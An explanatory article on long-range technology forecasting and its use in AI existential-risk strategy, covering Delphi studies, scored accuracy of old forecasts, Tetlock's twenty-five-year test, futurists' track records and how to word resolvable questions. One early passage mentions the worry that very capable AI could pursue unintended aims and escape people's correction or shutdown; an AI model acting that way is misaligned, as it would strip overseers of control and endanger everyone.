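# Forecasting Transformative Technology Decades Ahead for AI Existential Risk Strategy

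## What long-range technological forecasting is and why AI risk planning uses it

Technological forecasting is the practice of estimating which machines, materials and techniques people will have in the future, when they will have them and how widely they will use them. Governments and companies use it to decide what to research, buy, build or regulate. A forecast is long-range if its horizon, the time between when it is made and the date it concerns, is at least ten years. This threshold is an old convention. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "long-range" to mean roughly ten to fifty years. They observed that ordinary trend projections were usually fairly reliable five to ten years out, and that beyond this planners had to rely increasingly on intuition.

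People who plan against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence use long-range technological forecasting because much of what they might do depends on when very powerful AI arrives. They often use the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Four things a forecast can be about

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast broadly, as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or spread of a useful technology. Donald Schon, in an essay for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), divided technological change into three stages: invention is the creation of a product or process, innovation is its introduction into use, and diffusion is its later spread. For planning about AI, it helps to separate four questions: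 whether a technology is possible, when it arrives, how it develops (in what order, how fast, and in whose hands), and what it does to society.

It is easy to confuse when a technology will be feasible with whether people will accept it or how hard governments will pursue it, as Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study shows. When they asked one group of experts about chemical control over heredity, the answers varied widely. In later rounds, Gordon and Helmer narrowed the question to the feasibility of correcting hereditary defects and specified that they did not mean public acceptance. Another group, forecasting world population, largely agreed on when cheap contraceptives would become available but found it much harder to foresee how many people would accept them. A group forecasting weapons gave one set of dates assuming that governments carried on as they were and another assuming a crash programme,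 so a forecast date may depend on the effort assumed as much as on the engineering.

The experts on automation estimated when a machine would be able to answer the printed questions of a standard IQ test and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer therefore included "high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the world in 2000. Such a forecast covers performance and timing, but not what else the machine could do, who would own it, or what would happen to the people whose work it took over. A third of the experts expected automation to bring social upheaval, while the majority thought suitable countermeasures would prevent severe disruption.

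Schon thought that few users were interested in purely technological forecasts, and that most wanted a forecast of something else, such as employment or industrial growth, in which technology was one component. He also pointed out that nobody can predict technical change without assuming something about the economy and society, or predict economic and social change without assuming something about technology. Both remarks apply to AI. Someone may be almost sure that machines can match human experts, very unsure about the date, inclined to expect gradual progress, and doubtful that the result will be dangerous. Evidence about one of these beliefs may do little to settle the others.

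### Existential risk and the plans that depend on dates

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The main worry about AI is that systems far more capable than people could pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that people could no longer correct them or switch them off. A second worry is that a small group could use such systems to take lasting control over everyone else. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, accept that superintelligent AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, but think a mix of good and bad results is more likely than either extreme. They argue that less uncertainty about the timing of AI progress would help governments make decisions and help researchers in AI safety and AI governance choose what to work on.

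Several choices depend on when transformative AI will arrive. Funders must divide money between research that may produce results in two years and research that may need twenty, and decide how much to spend now and how much to hold back. Research groups choose between training students and hiring experts. Safety researchers have to guess which kinds of AI system will matter. Governments need time to write laws, set up inspectorates and negotiate treaties. Other choices depend more on whether progress is gradual or sudden, whether warning signs come first, and whether a few developers lead or many.

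Long-range forecasting is needed outside AI too, because anything that takes decades to build requires some view of what the world will be like when people use it. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the Daedalus issue, gave the example of American cities. He estimated that they were rebuilt on a thirty-five-year cycle, but Congress budgeted no money for commitments of that length.

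Forecasts of the distant future may be poor, but Gordon and Helmer argued that planners already act on beliefs about it, so it is better to draw those beliefs systematically from recognised experts than to rely on casual guesses. The National Research Council considers a forecast successful if it leads people to make better decisions than they would have made without it, even if the forecast is inaccurate. The National Academies, the council's parent body, similarly value forecasting for reducing surprises. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from a research institute for systems analysis, proposes judging a forecast by how well it separates uncertainty that more work could remove from uncertainty that would remain.

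Usefulness is a reasonable aim for a forecast, since a planner who refuses to forecast still acts as if some date were correct. But it is too lenient a standard for judging forecasts, because nobody observes the decisions that would have been made without them, and the council itself concedes that only hindsight shows whether a decision was good. A badly wrong forecast can also do harm by making planners more confident in sending money and people to the wrong place. Accuracy on past questions is therefore still the best evidence a planner can ask for, even when the aim is usefulness.

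### From the Air Force to AI strategy

The modern practice began with the American military. In 1944 General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, set up a scientific advisory group under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. The group's 1945 report, *Toward New Horizons*, surveyed the technology that had come out of the war and proposed research for the years ahead. The National Research Council treats it as arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation created soon afterwards to assist the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, which questions experts in several anonymous rounds.

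Gordon and Helmer used Delphi at RAND for their 1964 study, which looked as far as fifty years ahead on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one of four successive questionnaires. More than half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, so the results reflect one institution's outlook to a degree that later users could easily forget. The study also bears directly on catastrophic risk. In January 1964 the experts on war gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of another major war within 25 years, which Gordon and Helmer called intolerable. They then reported which preventive measures the experts favoured and how far these might lower the danger. Such a forecast is partly meant to prompt action that makes war less likely, and the absence of a war afterwards does not show that 20% was too high.

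Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND as a nuclear strategist, brought the work to a larger public. He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and he and Anthony Wiener wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) there. In a Daedalus essay the same year, they identified long-running trends, extended them into what they called a "surprise-free" projection, and described a standard future world with several variations. They also listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought almost certain within thirty-three years, from new uses of lasers to human hibernation. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that a later panel of judges rated about 45% of the book's list as accurate. Bell was warier than Kahn at the time. He wrote that no reliable methods of prediction existed, even for technology, and that the serious task was to define alternatives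 among which a society could choose.

Companies widely adopted technological forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s, but people worried about AI took it up much later. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), included it in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series of posts on work that donors could fund. His example was Norman Rasmussen's analysis of nuclear power plants, which anticipated several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. One reader asked whether a policymaker could have known beforehand to trust Rasmussen over the other experts, or whether Muehlhauser had merely picked the one who turned out to be right. The same question applies to any striking forecast that people quote after the event. Another reader credited Rasmussen's fault tree, a diagram that traces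 how the failures of single components combine into an accident. That at least points to a method that others could have recognised in advance.

Funders became involved soon after. In January 2014 MIRI staff discussed existential risk strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a conversation that Muehlhauser and his colleagues recorded and transcribed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, published notes of talks that February with senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Tom Mitchell. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gave forecasting its own chapter in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which it wrote for prospective grantees. Elsewhere in the survey, the institute asks whether anyone can foresee the automation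 of an industry twenty years ahead, ten years, six months, or not at all. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he examined the record of old forecasts to inform its long-term giving. Even so, when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts in 2020 what the field should study, they found little earlier work to build on beyond surveys, some trend extrapolations and work by AI Impacts, a small non-profit.

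As of 2026, several organisations work on the problem full time. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known, and models when AI might reach given levels of ability. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems and projects the trends. METR tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure, the METR time horizon, is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. It is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters, and research on how to reward honest answers to questions that won't be resolved for many years. The institute's chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is known for studying superforecasters, generalists with a measured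 record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

### The basic tools

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. For any year, it gives the probability that AI will have reached that level by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. That leaves a 40% chance of arrival between 2030 and 2045, and a 20% chance of arrival after 2100 or never. The median is 2045, the year by which arrival is as likely as not. A planner who hears only the median misses the 10% chance of arrival by 2030, which may matter most to a safety programme.

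Groups also have medians, and confusing them with individual medians leads to mistakes. Gordon and Helmer asked each expert to spread probability over several periods, found the year by which that person's probability reached 50%, and then took the median of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, it was 1975. A quarter of the experts gave a year before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988. The gap between 1972 and 1988 measures how far the experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. If they had all held the same very wide distribution, there would have been no gap.

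A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. If 12 of 60 comparable research programmes had reached their goal within twenty years, the base rate would be 20%, and a forecaster could start there and adjust. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which past cases are comparable.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is necessary but easy to achieve. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting points out that anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to heads on each toss of a fair coin. Judging a forecaster therefore also requires a baseline, a simple method that answers the same questions and that the forecaster ought to beat, such as a straight-line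 extension of the past trend, a poll of educated people, or random guessing. Tetlock's early tournaments offered fixed sets of answers, so he could compare his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that would be right half the time on questions with two options and a third of the time on questions with three.

The Brier score puts accuracy into one number. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over *N* forecasts:

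Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes it a convenient baseline.

The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. If the real chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term, which the forecaster can't control, is large for events that are close to a coin toss and small for events that are nearly certain either way, so Brier scores can be compared fairly only between people who answered the same questions.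 Open Philanthropy likewise notes that forecasters in sport or weather may score better than those who study rare disasters simply because their questions are easier.

All of these measures need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true, and many forecasts whose dates have passed. Transformative AI will arrive only once, if it arrives at all. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will still be wrong one time in ten and score 0.81, so a single success or miss proves little. Any confidence in an AI timeline therefore has to come largely from how accurate similar forecasts have been for other technologies over similar horizons.

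## What is known about the accuracy of forecasts made decades ahead

Few people have taken a large set of old long-range forecasts and counted how many came true. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for such counts and cited only four, all with serious flaws. He considered scoring old forecasts himself but decided it would not be worth the effort. He then paid the researchers behind one of the four studies to produce a follow-up, but found that hard to learn from as well. Most other arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with supporters of long-range forecasting listing old predictions that looked prescient and skeptics listing ones that had failed badly.

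A proper experiment would ask many forecasters many long-range questions, vary the methods they used and compare their accuracy, but it would produce no results for at least ten years. Researchers have therefore mostly scored forecasts that other people made for other purposes and rarely wrote with scoring in mind.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Even a precise one may be impossible to check, because agencies change what they measure over thirty years. In 1967, for example, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers who later tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

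Most forecasters also did not state their confidence, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different readers take to mean very different probabilities. Without numerical probabilities, nobody can measure the forecasters' calibration or calculate their Brier scores.

It is also impossible to tell how much skill the successful forecasts took, because hardly anyone polled educated people at the time on the same questions. Two of the studies that Muehlhauser examined used an artificial set of random guesses as a baseline instead, but he did not find the comparison convincing.

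The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one who wrote or funded even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked how the forecasts turned out. Forecasters rarely competed on the same questions, and some studies that did plan to check their forecasts used scoring rules that failed to reward honest probabilities. A poor record is therefore hard to interpret, because forecasters who expected to be scored might have done better.

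If panels using the Delphi method were more accurate than lone authors, the cause could be the method, better recruits or easier questions. Separating these explanations requires random assignment or something close to it, which very few studies have. Study results may also not apply to Open Philanthropy's staff. They wrote their forecasts quickly, often about events with no precedent, which should make them less accurate than the subjects of a careful study. But many of them had practised calibration and knew to start from base rates, which should make them more accurate.

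In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found little earlier work on AI forecasting and asked experts to rate possible research questions from 1 to 5. The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62) and how effective long-term AI forecasting could be as the least feasible to answer (2.13). Their ratings suggest that the evidence planners most need is the hardest to get, though only eight or nine people rated each question.

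Since then, a set of political forecasts made twenty-five years ahead has reached its target date, and two writers have assessed the records of well-known futurists and come to opposite conclusions. Some forecasts of AI progress can also now be checked, though most were made only a few years ahead. A 2022 tournament on existential risk collected probabilities for dates as late as 2100, which nobody can score yet.

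### Counting hits in old technology forecasts

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred technical innovations is one of the few collections of forecasts with a published accuracy score. Richard Albright had eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 or 2 meant the prediction had come true (1 for a remarkable prediction, 2 for a good one), a 3 meant it might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant it had failed. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave good ratings to direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and very poor ones to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

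Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field, according to Albright's 2002 paper, as reported in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Albright attributed the difference to the fact that by 1967 these technologies had long been growing more capable and cheaper, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

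Kahn and Wiener also gave some indication of their confidence, which is unusual. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found to support a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered milder readings but rejected them because the book also lists "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener put the odds of those at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Each of the hundred innovations on the main list must therefore have had a probability above 83%. If they had given every item 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% throughout.

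Fye and colleagues (2013) measured the timing accuracy of forecasts that each named a year for some technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that year, so a forecast made ten years ahead had a margin of three years each way. About 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at horizons of eleven years or more. The team excluded horizons of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% figure does not cover forecasts made thirty or fifty years ahead.

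Only one study in the group had a built-in comparison with guessing. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, Parente and Anderson-Parente found that thirteen of the eighteen predictions (72%) were right. Tossing a coin for each development would produce thirteen or more correct answers about one time in twenty. This is modest evidence of skill on a single topic, and an ordinary nurse or hospital manager might have done as well.

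A more favourable result comes from TechCast, a project that has long asked experts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. William Halal reported in 2013 that the typical error in its ten-year forecasts ranged from one year in one direction to three in the other. The project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30%, so the judges had some freedom in choosing the date.

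Kott and Perconti carried out the most detailed of these studies, on military technology. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described war in 2020 and chose five very different sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. From these they extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, leaving out anything too vague to assess. They also removed caveats. If an author had written that a weapon might exist by 2020 provided research went well, they changed the statement to say that it would exist by then.

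Ten senior US Army scientists then judged the statements, each skipping those outside their expertise. A technology counted as real if anyone in a developed country had built a complete system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Statements on sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those on weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, a gap similar to the one Albright found.

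Kott and Perconti concluded that long-term technology forecasts can be quite accurate. Their paper also reports that 89% of the statements pointed to a field where research was active and had made progress, but forecasts could meet that standard even if none of the predicted machines existed. Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the Army's research laboratory, so they had a professional interest in showing that such forecasts can guide research spending. Their judges also came from the Army. This is no reason to dismiss the 0.76 figure, but it would be more persuasive if outsiders had repeated the scoring.

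Muehlhauser commissioned a study by Carrie Mullins (2018) to fill this gap with forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins registered her plan in advance and published the forecasts she used, but she treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. For example, one forecast from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. If cars had reached 28 miles per gallon in 1985 and stayed there, the forecast would have been correct about the level in 2000, but wrong if read as a claim about when cars would first reach that level. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though other researchers could rescore its forecasts by different rules.

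### How 14% and 76% can both be true

Most of the apparent conflict between Fye's 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes from what each team counted as a success. Suppose that in 1990 someone predicts a new kind of sensor for 2010. For this twenty-year horizon, Fye's rule allows an error of six years either way, so the sensor must appear between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti's rule counts the forecast as a success if the sensor exists by 2010.

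| Year the sensor arrives | Near the named year (Fye's rule) | In existence by the named year (Kott and Perconti's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Wrong | Right |
| 2007 | Right | Right |
| 2014 | Right | Wrong |
| 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |

A forecaster who always predicts events later than they happen will score badly under Fye's rule and very well under the other rule. Fye's rule allows a wider margin of error at longer horizons, so the drop from 38% to 14% is not simply due to judging distant forecasts by the same margin as near ones.

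The collections of forecasts differ, as do the rules for judging them. Kott and Perconti chose sources with enough technical detail to judge, and people who can supply such detail probably know more than the average forecaster. Some of the forecasts were also not very bold. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, although the American V-22 Osprey, which has them, had first flown in 1989. Even so, most of the judges gave that forecast only half credit. Other forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on an aerial gunship, while another predicted none on any ground or air platform.

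Kott and Perconti scored the statements in 2018, two years early. This probably made little difference, and for most statements the extra time could only have helped the forecasts. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they did not count technologies that arrived by 2020 but that none of the five sources had predicted. An army that prepares for every weapon on a list with a 76% success rate may still lose to a weapon that the list left out. All the studies that start from a list of predictions have the same gap, which matters especially for catastrophic risk because the danger may come from something that nobody thought to forecast.

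The record is more encouraging for a planner who wants to know whether transformative AI will exist by 2050, the kind of question Kott and Perconti studied, than for one who needs the date to within a few years, the kind Fye studied. If Albright was right about the cause of information technology's 80–87% success rate, that rate applies to quantities with a steady trend, such as the price of computation, and cannot be assumed for AI as a whole. Whether a machine could run a company or a laboratory is a different sort of question, and none of these studies contains enough forecasts like it to give a separate success rate.

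### A twenty-five-year test with stated probabilities

None of these studies could score probabilities, because the forecasters had not given any. Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, which began in the 1980s, did collect probabilities. Its best-known result, from a 2005 book, is that expert accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. Open Philanthropy points out that the decline was smaller than this summary suggests, and that the book covered only a few ten-year forecasts and none at twenty-five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results of the twenty-five-year forecasts on nuclear weapons and borders, which had all come due by 2022.

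Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and twenty-five years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because it was central to their professional work, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders by a similar test. The rest were well-educated generalists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

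Tetlock's team chose nuclear status and borders as topics because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance. The team wanted events that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over twenty-five years, so that the answers would be neither obvious nor impossible to predict. It then compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other gives every case the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The figures below are Brier scores, so lower is better.

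| | Experts | Non-experts | True frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, all horizons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, all horizons | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat both rules at twenty-five years, which is the best evidence so far that people can make useful probability forecasts that far ahead. The nuclear experts beat the rules by a wide margin, but the border experts had no advantage over the generalists.

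The nuclear result rests on only three countries that became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The analysis counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups had judged them. Tetlock's team also treated each country at each horizon as a separate case in its main statistical test, although a person who was right about Pakistan at ten years was likely to be right at twenty-five. The experts' advantage is therefore less certain than the reported significance level suggests. Still, the experts distinguished the countries that went nuclear from less likely candidates more sharply than the non-experts did. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to critics by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the average twenty-five-year forecasts. For the three countries that went nuclear, the experts averaged between 71% and 75% and the non-experts between 51%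 and 54%. For twelve less likely candidates, the experts averaged 4% and the non-experts 8%.

The reply also reports how well each group separated events that happened from events that did not. This is measured as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, the experts' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the non-experts' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75. How fast accuracy declines evidently depends on the subject, and a single rule such as "nothing beyond five years" does not fit these data.

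The probability scale was poorly suited to rare events. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the instructions told people to round down if they felt the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues correctly say that this hardly affects the Brier scores, but it means the study cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 4% one, which is a skill that people who work on existential risk need.

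The forecasts of nuclear war, which only the 1997 group made, show a related difficulty. The proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear war within twenty-five years at 11% on average, against 18% for the others. None occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters who give a catastrophe a low probability look better each year it doesn't happen, whether or not they were right about the risk, and after human extinction nobody would be left to correct that impression.

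Tetlock's team suggests switching to logarithmic scoring for such questions. A forecaster who gave probability *f* to an event that happened then receives a penalty of −ln(*f*). Lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the penalty from 2.3 to 4.6 if the event occurs. The Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, so it gives a forecaster much less reason to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one.

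Poast, one of three political scientists who published commentaries on the study, noted in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023) that the forecasters had classified more than 90% of cases correctly, and concluded that forecasting was good but that expertise "appears overrated". Answering "no" to every question would have been almost as accurate, at about 92% on nuclear weapons and 85% on borders, compared with 94–96% and 89–90% for the forecasters. The Brier scores are stronger evidence, and the experts had better ones on nuclear weapons.

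Poast's other objection is stronger. He argued that a good theory gives conditional forecasts, and that scoring them as plain yes or no can misjudge them. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, but he assumed that the NATO alliance would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the forecast was never tested. Many statements about AI similarly assume that investment continues or that no government steps in. Such conditions can also protect a forecaster from being wrong, so it matters that forecasters write them down beforehand, as Mearsheimer did in a footnote.

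Daniel Treisman and Etel Solingen tried to explain why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Treisman argued that expertise should help most when events have causes regular enough for a specialist to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated local reasons. Solingen suspected that the generalists had relied too much on a popular theory that threatened states seek their own weapons. In support of this, Tetlock and colleagues found that the generalists had given higher probabilities than the experts to six of the theory's eight false positives, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and the next test of this kind would not finish until about 2049.

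### The dispute over futurists' records

Philosophers and funders who plan around AI have also argued about the predictions of famous futurists, a looser body of evidence, because sceptics often dismiss AI timelines by saying that past thinkers were bad at predicting the future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, set out to test this claim in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity.

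Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions about future technology by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He could not be accused of choosing people who had become famous by being right, because all three were famous for entertaining readers. Arb took the predictions from about a third of their non-fiction and rated each for correctness and difficulty. Karnofsky looked at those made at least thirty years ahead. Asimov got about half of his right, including some that seemed far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, helped by safe predictions such as that there would be no time travel.

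Karnofsky concluded that the three forecasters were mediocre as a group but far from clueless. They had mostly guessed off the cuff, so he expected people who weigh arguments, consult experts and practise calibration to do better, and thought forecasts of transformative AI deserved to be taken much more seriously.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher conclusion in *Futurist predictions* (2022). He took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as strictly as the wording allowed. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of accelerating technology, was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others' predictions were too vague to score. Luu blamed superficial knowledge, a habit of applying one big idea to everything, and a failure to study past mistakes. For example, Kurzweil wrote in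 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. When that did not happen, he changed the date but kept using the same method.

Luu then looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw much of what the internet would become. Luu thought deep knowledge of the subject explained their success. But he admits that he chose these people from memory because they had been right, so their records cannot show that deep knowledge usually makes forecasts accurate. Yegge's predictions also mostly concerned the following five to ten years.

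Some of the gap between the two verdicts comes from grading. An article that Luu quotes credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but when Luu graded the list of predictions it linked to, he got 7%. Arb had sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Luu objected that Karnofsky left the third group out of his percentages. If a writer has forty predictions right, forty wrong and twenty near misses, dropping the near misses gives 50% accuracy and counting them as failures gives 40%. Luu also found statements in Arb's "right" column that he would not have called predictions, such as a remark that something "may well" happen.

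Karnofsky and Luu differed over how to combine ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong had rated 105 of the predictions, and Karnofsky relied on a total in which 12% of all ratings were "true". But volunteers could skip predictions, so that figure gives more weight to the predictions that more people rated. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three rounded to "true". He is clearly right on this point, since the question is how many predictions came true.

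Luu's stricter grading does not overturn Karnofsky's main result, since Luu himself says that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still come out well ahead of the futurists on his list. Estimated accuracy ranges from a few per cent for some professional futurists to perhaps a third or more for a thoughtful novelist, and neither author has a baseline for judging how hard the predictions were. A forecaster with a low success rate may still be worth reading if one prediction in twenty correctly foresees a revolution that nobody else expected, although Luu found that Kurzweil's successful predictions were mostly his dull ones.

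Karnofsky and Luu disagree more fundamentally about whether care and effort improve long-range forecasts. Karnofsky thought they probably do. Luu replied that attaching a probability to a guess does not make it better informed, and that the AI forecasts Karnofsky favoured depended heavily on a few uncertain inputs. Karnofsky's view is reasonable but has not been tested directly, because nobody has compared careful and casual forecasts of the same distant technologies. The twenty-five-year study partially supports it, since specialist knowledge greatly improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but did not improve forecasts about borders.

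More track records may soon become available, because scoring them is taking less work. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had language models extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The better of the two models, OpenAI's o1, found ten of the fourteen predictions Arb had identified, and its grades matched Arb's on seven of those ten. Far stronger models have since replaced o1, and someone could probably use them to score hundreds of past thinkers. Spicer warns, however, that Brier scores make no sense for such texts. Calculating them requires a probability for each prediction, and Asimov never said how confident he was.

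## Wording a forecast so that it can be judged

The first practical step in forecasting AI is to replace a phrase such as "powerful AI" with an event described so clearly that a stranger could tell decades later whether it had happened, without asking what the forecaster meant.

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy compares precise old forecasts with vague ones. The precise ones include a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The carbon dioxide level was about 370, so that forecast was clearly wrong. The vague ones include a 1964 forecast of sophisticated "high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with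 wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

A forecast can also lose precision after it is made. Gordon and Helmer's question specified an IQ score for machines, which a stranger could check, but their sketch of the year 2000 left out the score and referred only to "high-IQ machines".

### The clairvoyance test

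Decision analysts check wording by imagining a clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper, statistic and instrument reading but has no judgment. A question passes the clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. Even the fuel forecast fails this test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the average covered new cars or all cars on the road, which include many older, less efficient models.

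Ordinary verbs cause much of the ambiguity in forecasts. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will "expand" to London. That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives an example of a better-worded question, about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Its conditions include SpaceX confirming the landing and a completed excursion outside the craft on the Martian surface.

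Resolution criteria need to name a source as well as an event, because judges have only the records that survive. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found figures for other years and had to guess. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for an AI agent that vets questions. The agent must check that the date is clear, that a threshold distinguishes "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", that the source will give one relevant number, and that no technicality could produce an answer contrary to the spirit of the question. Finally, it must check whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

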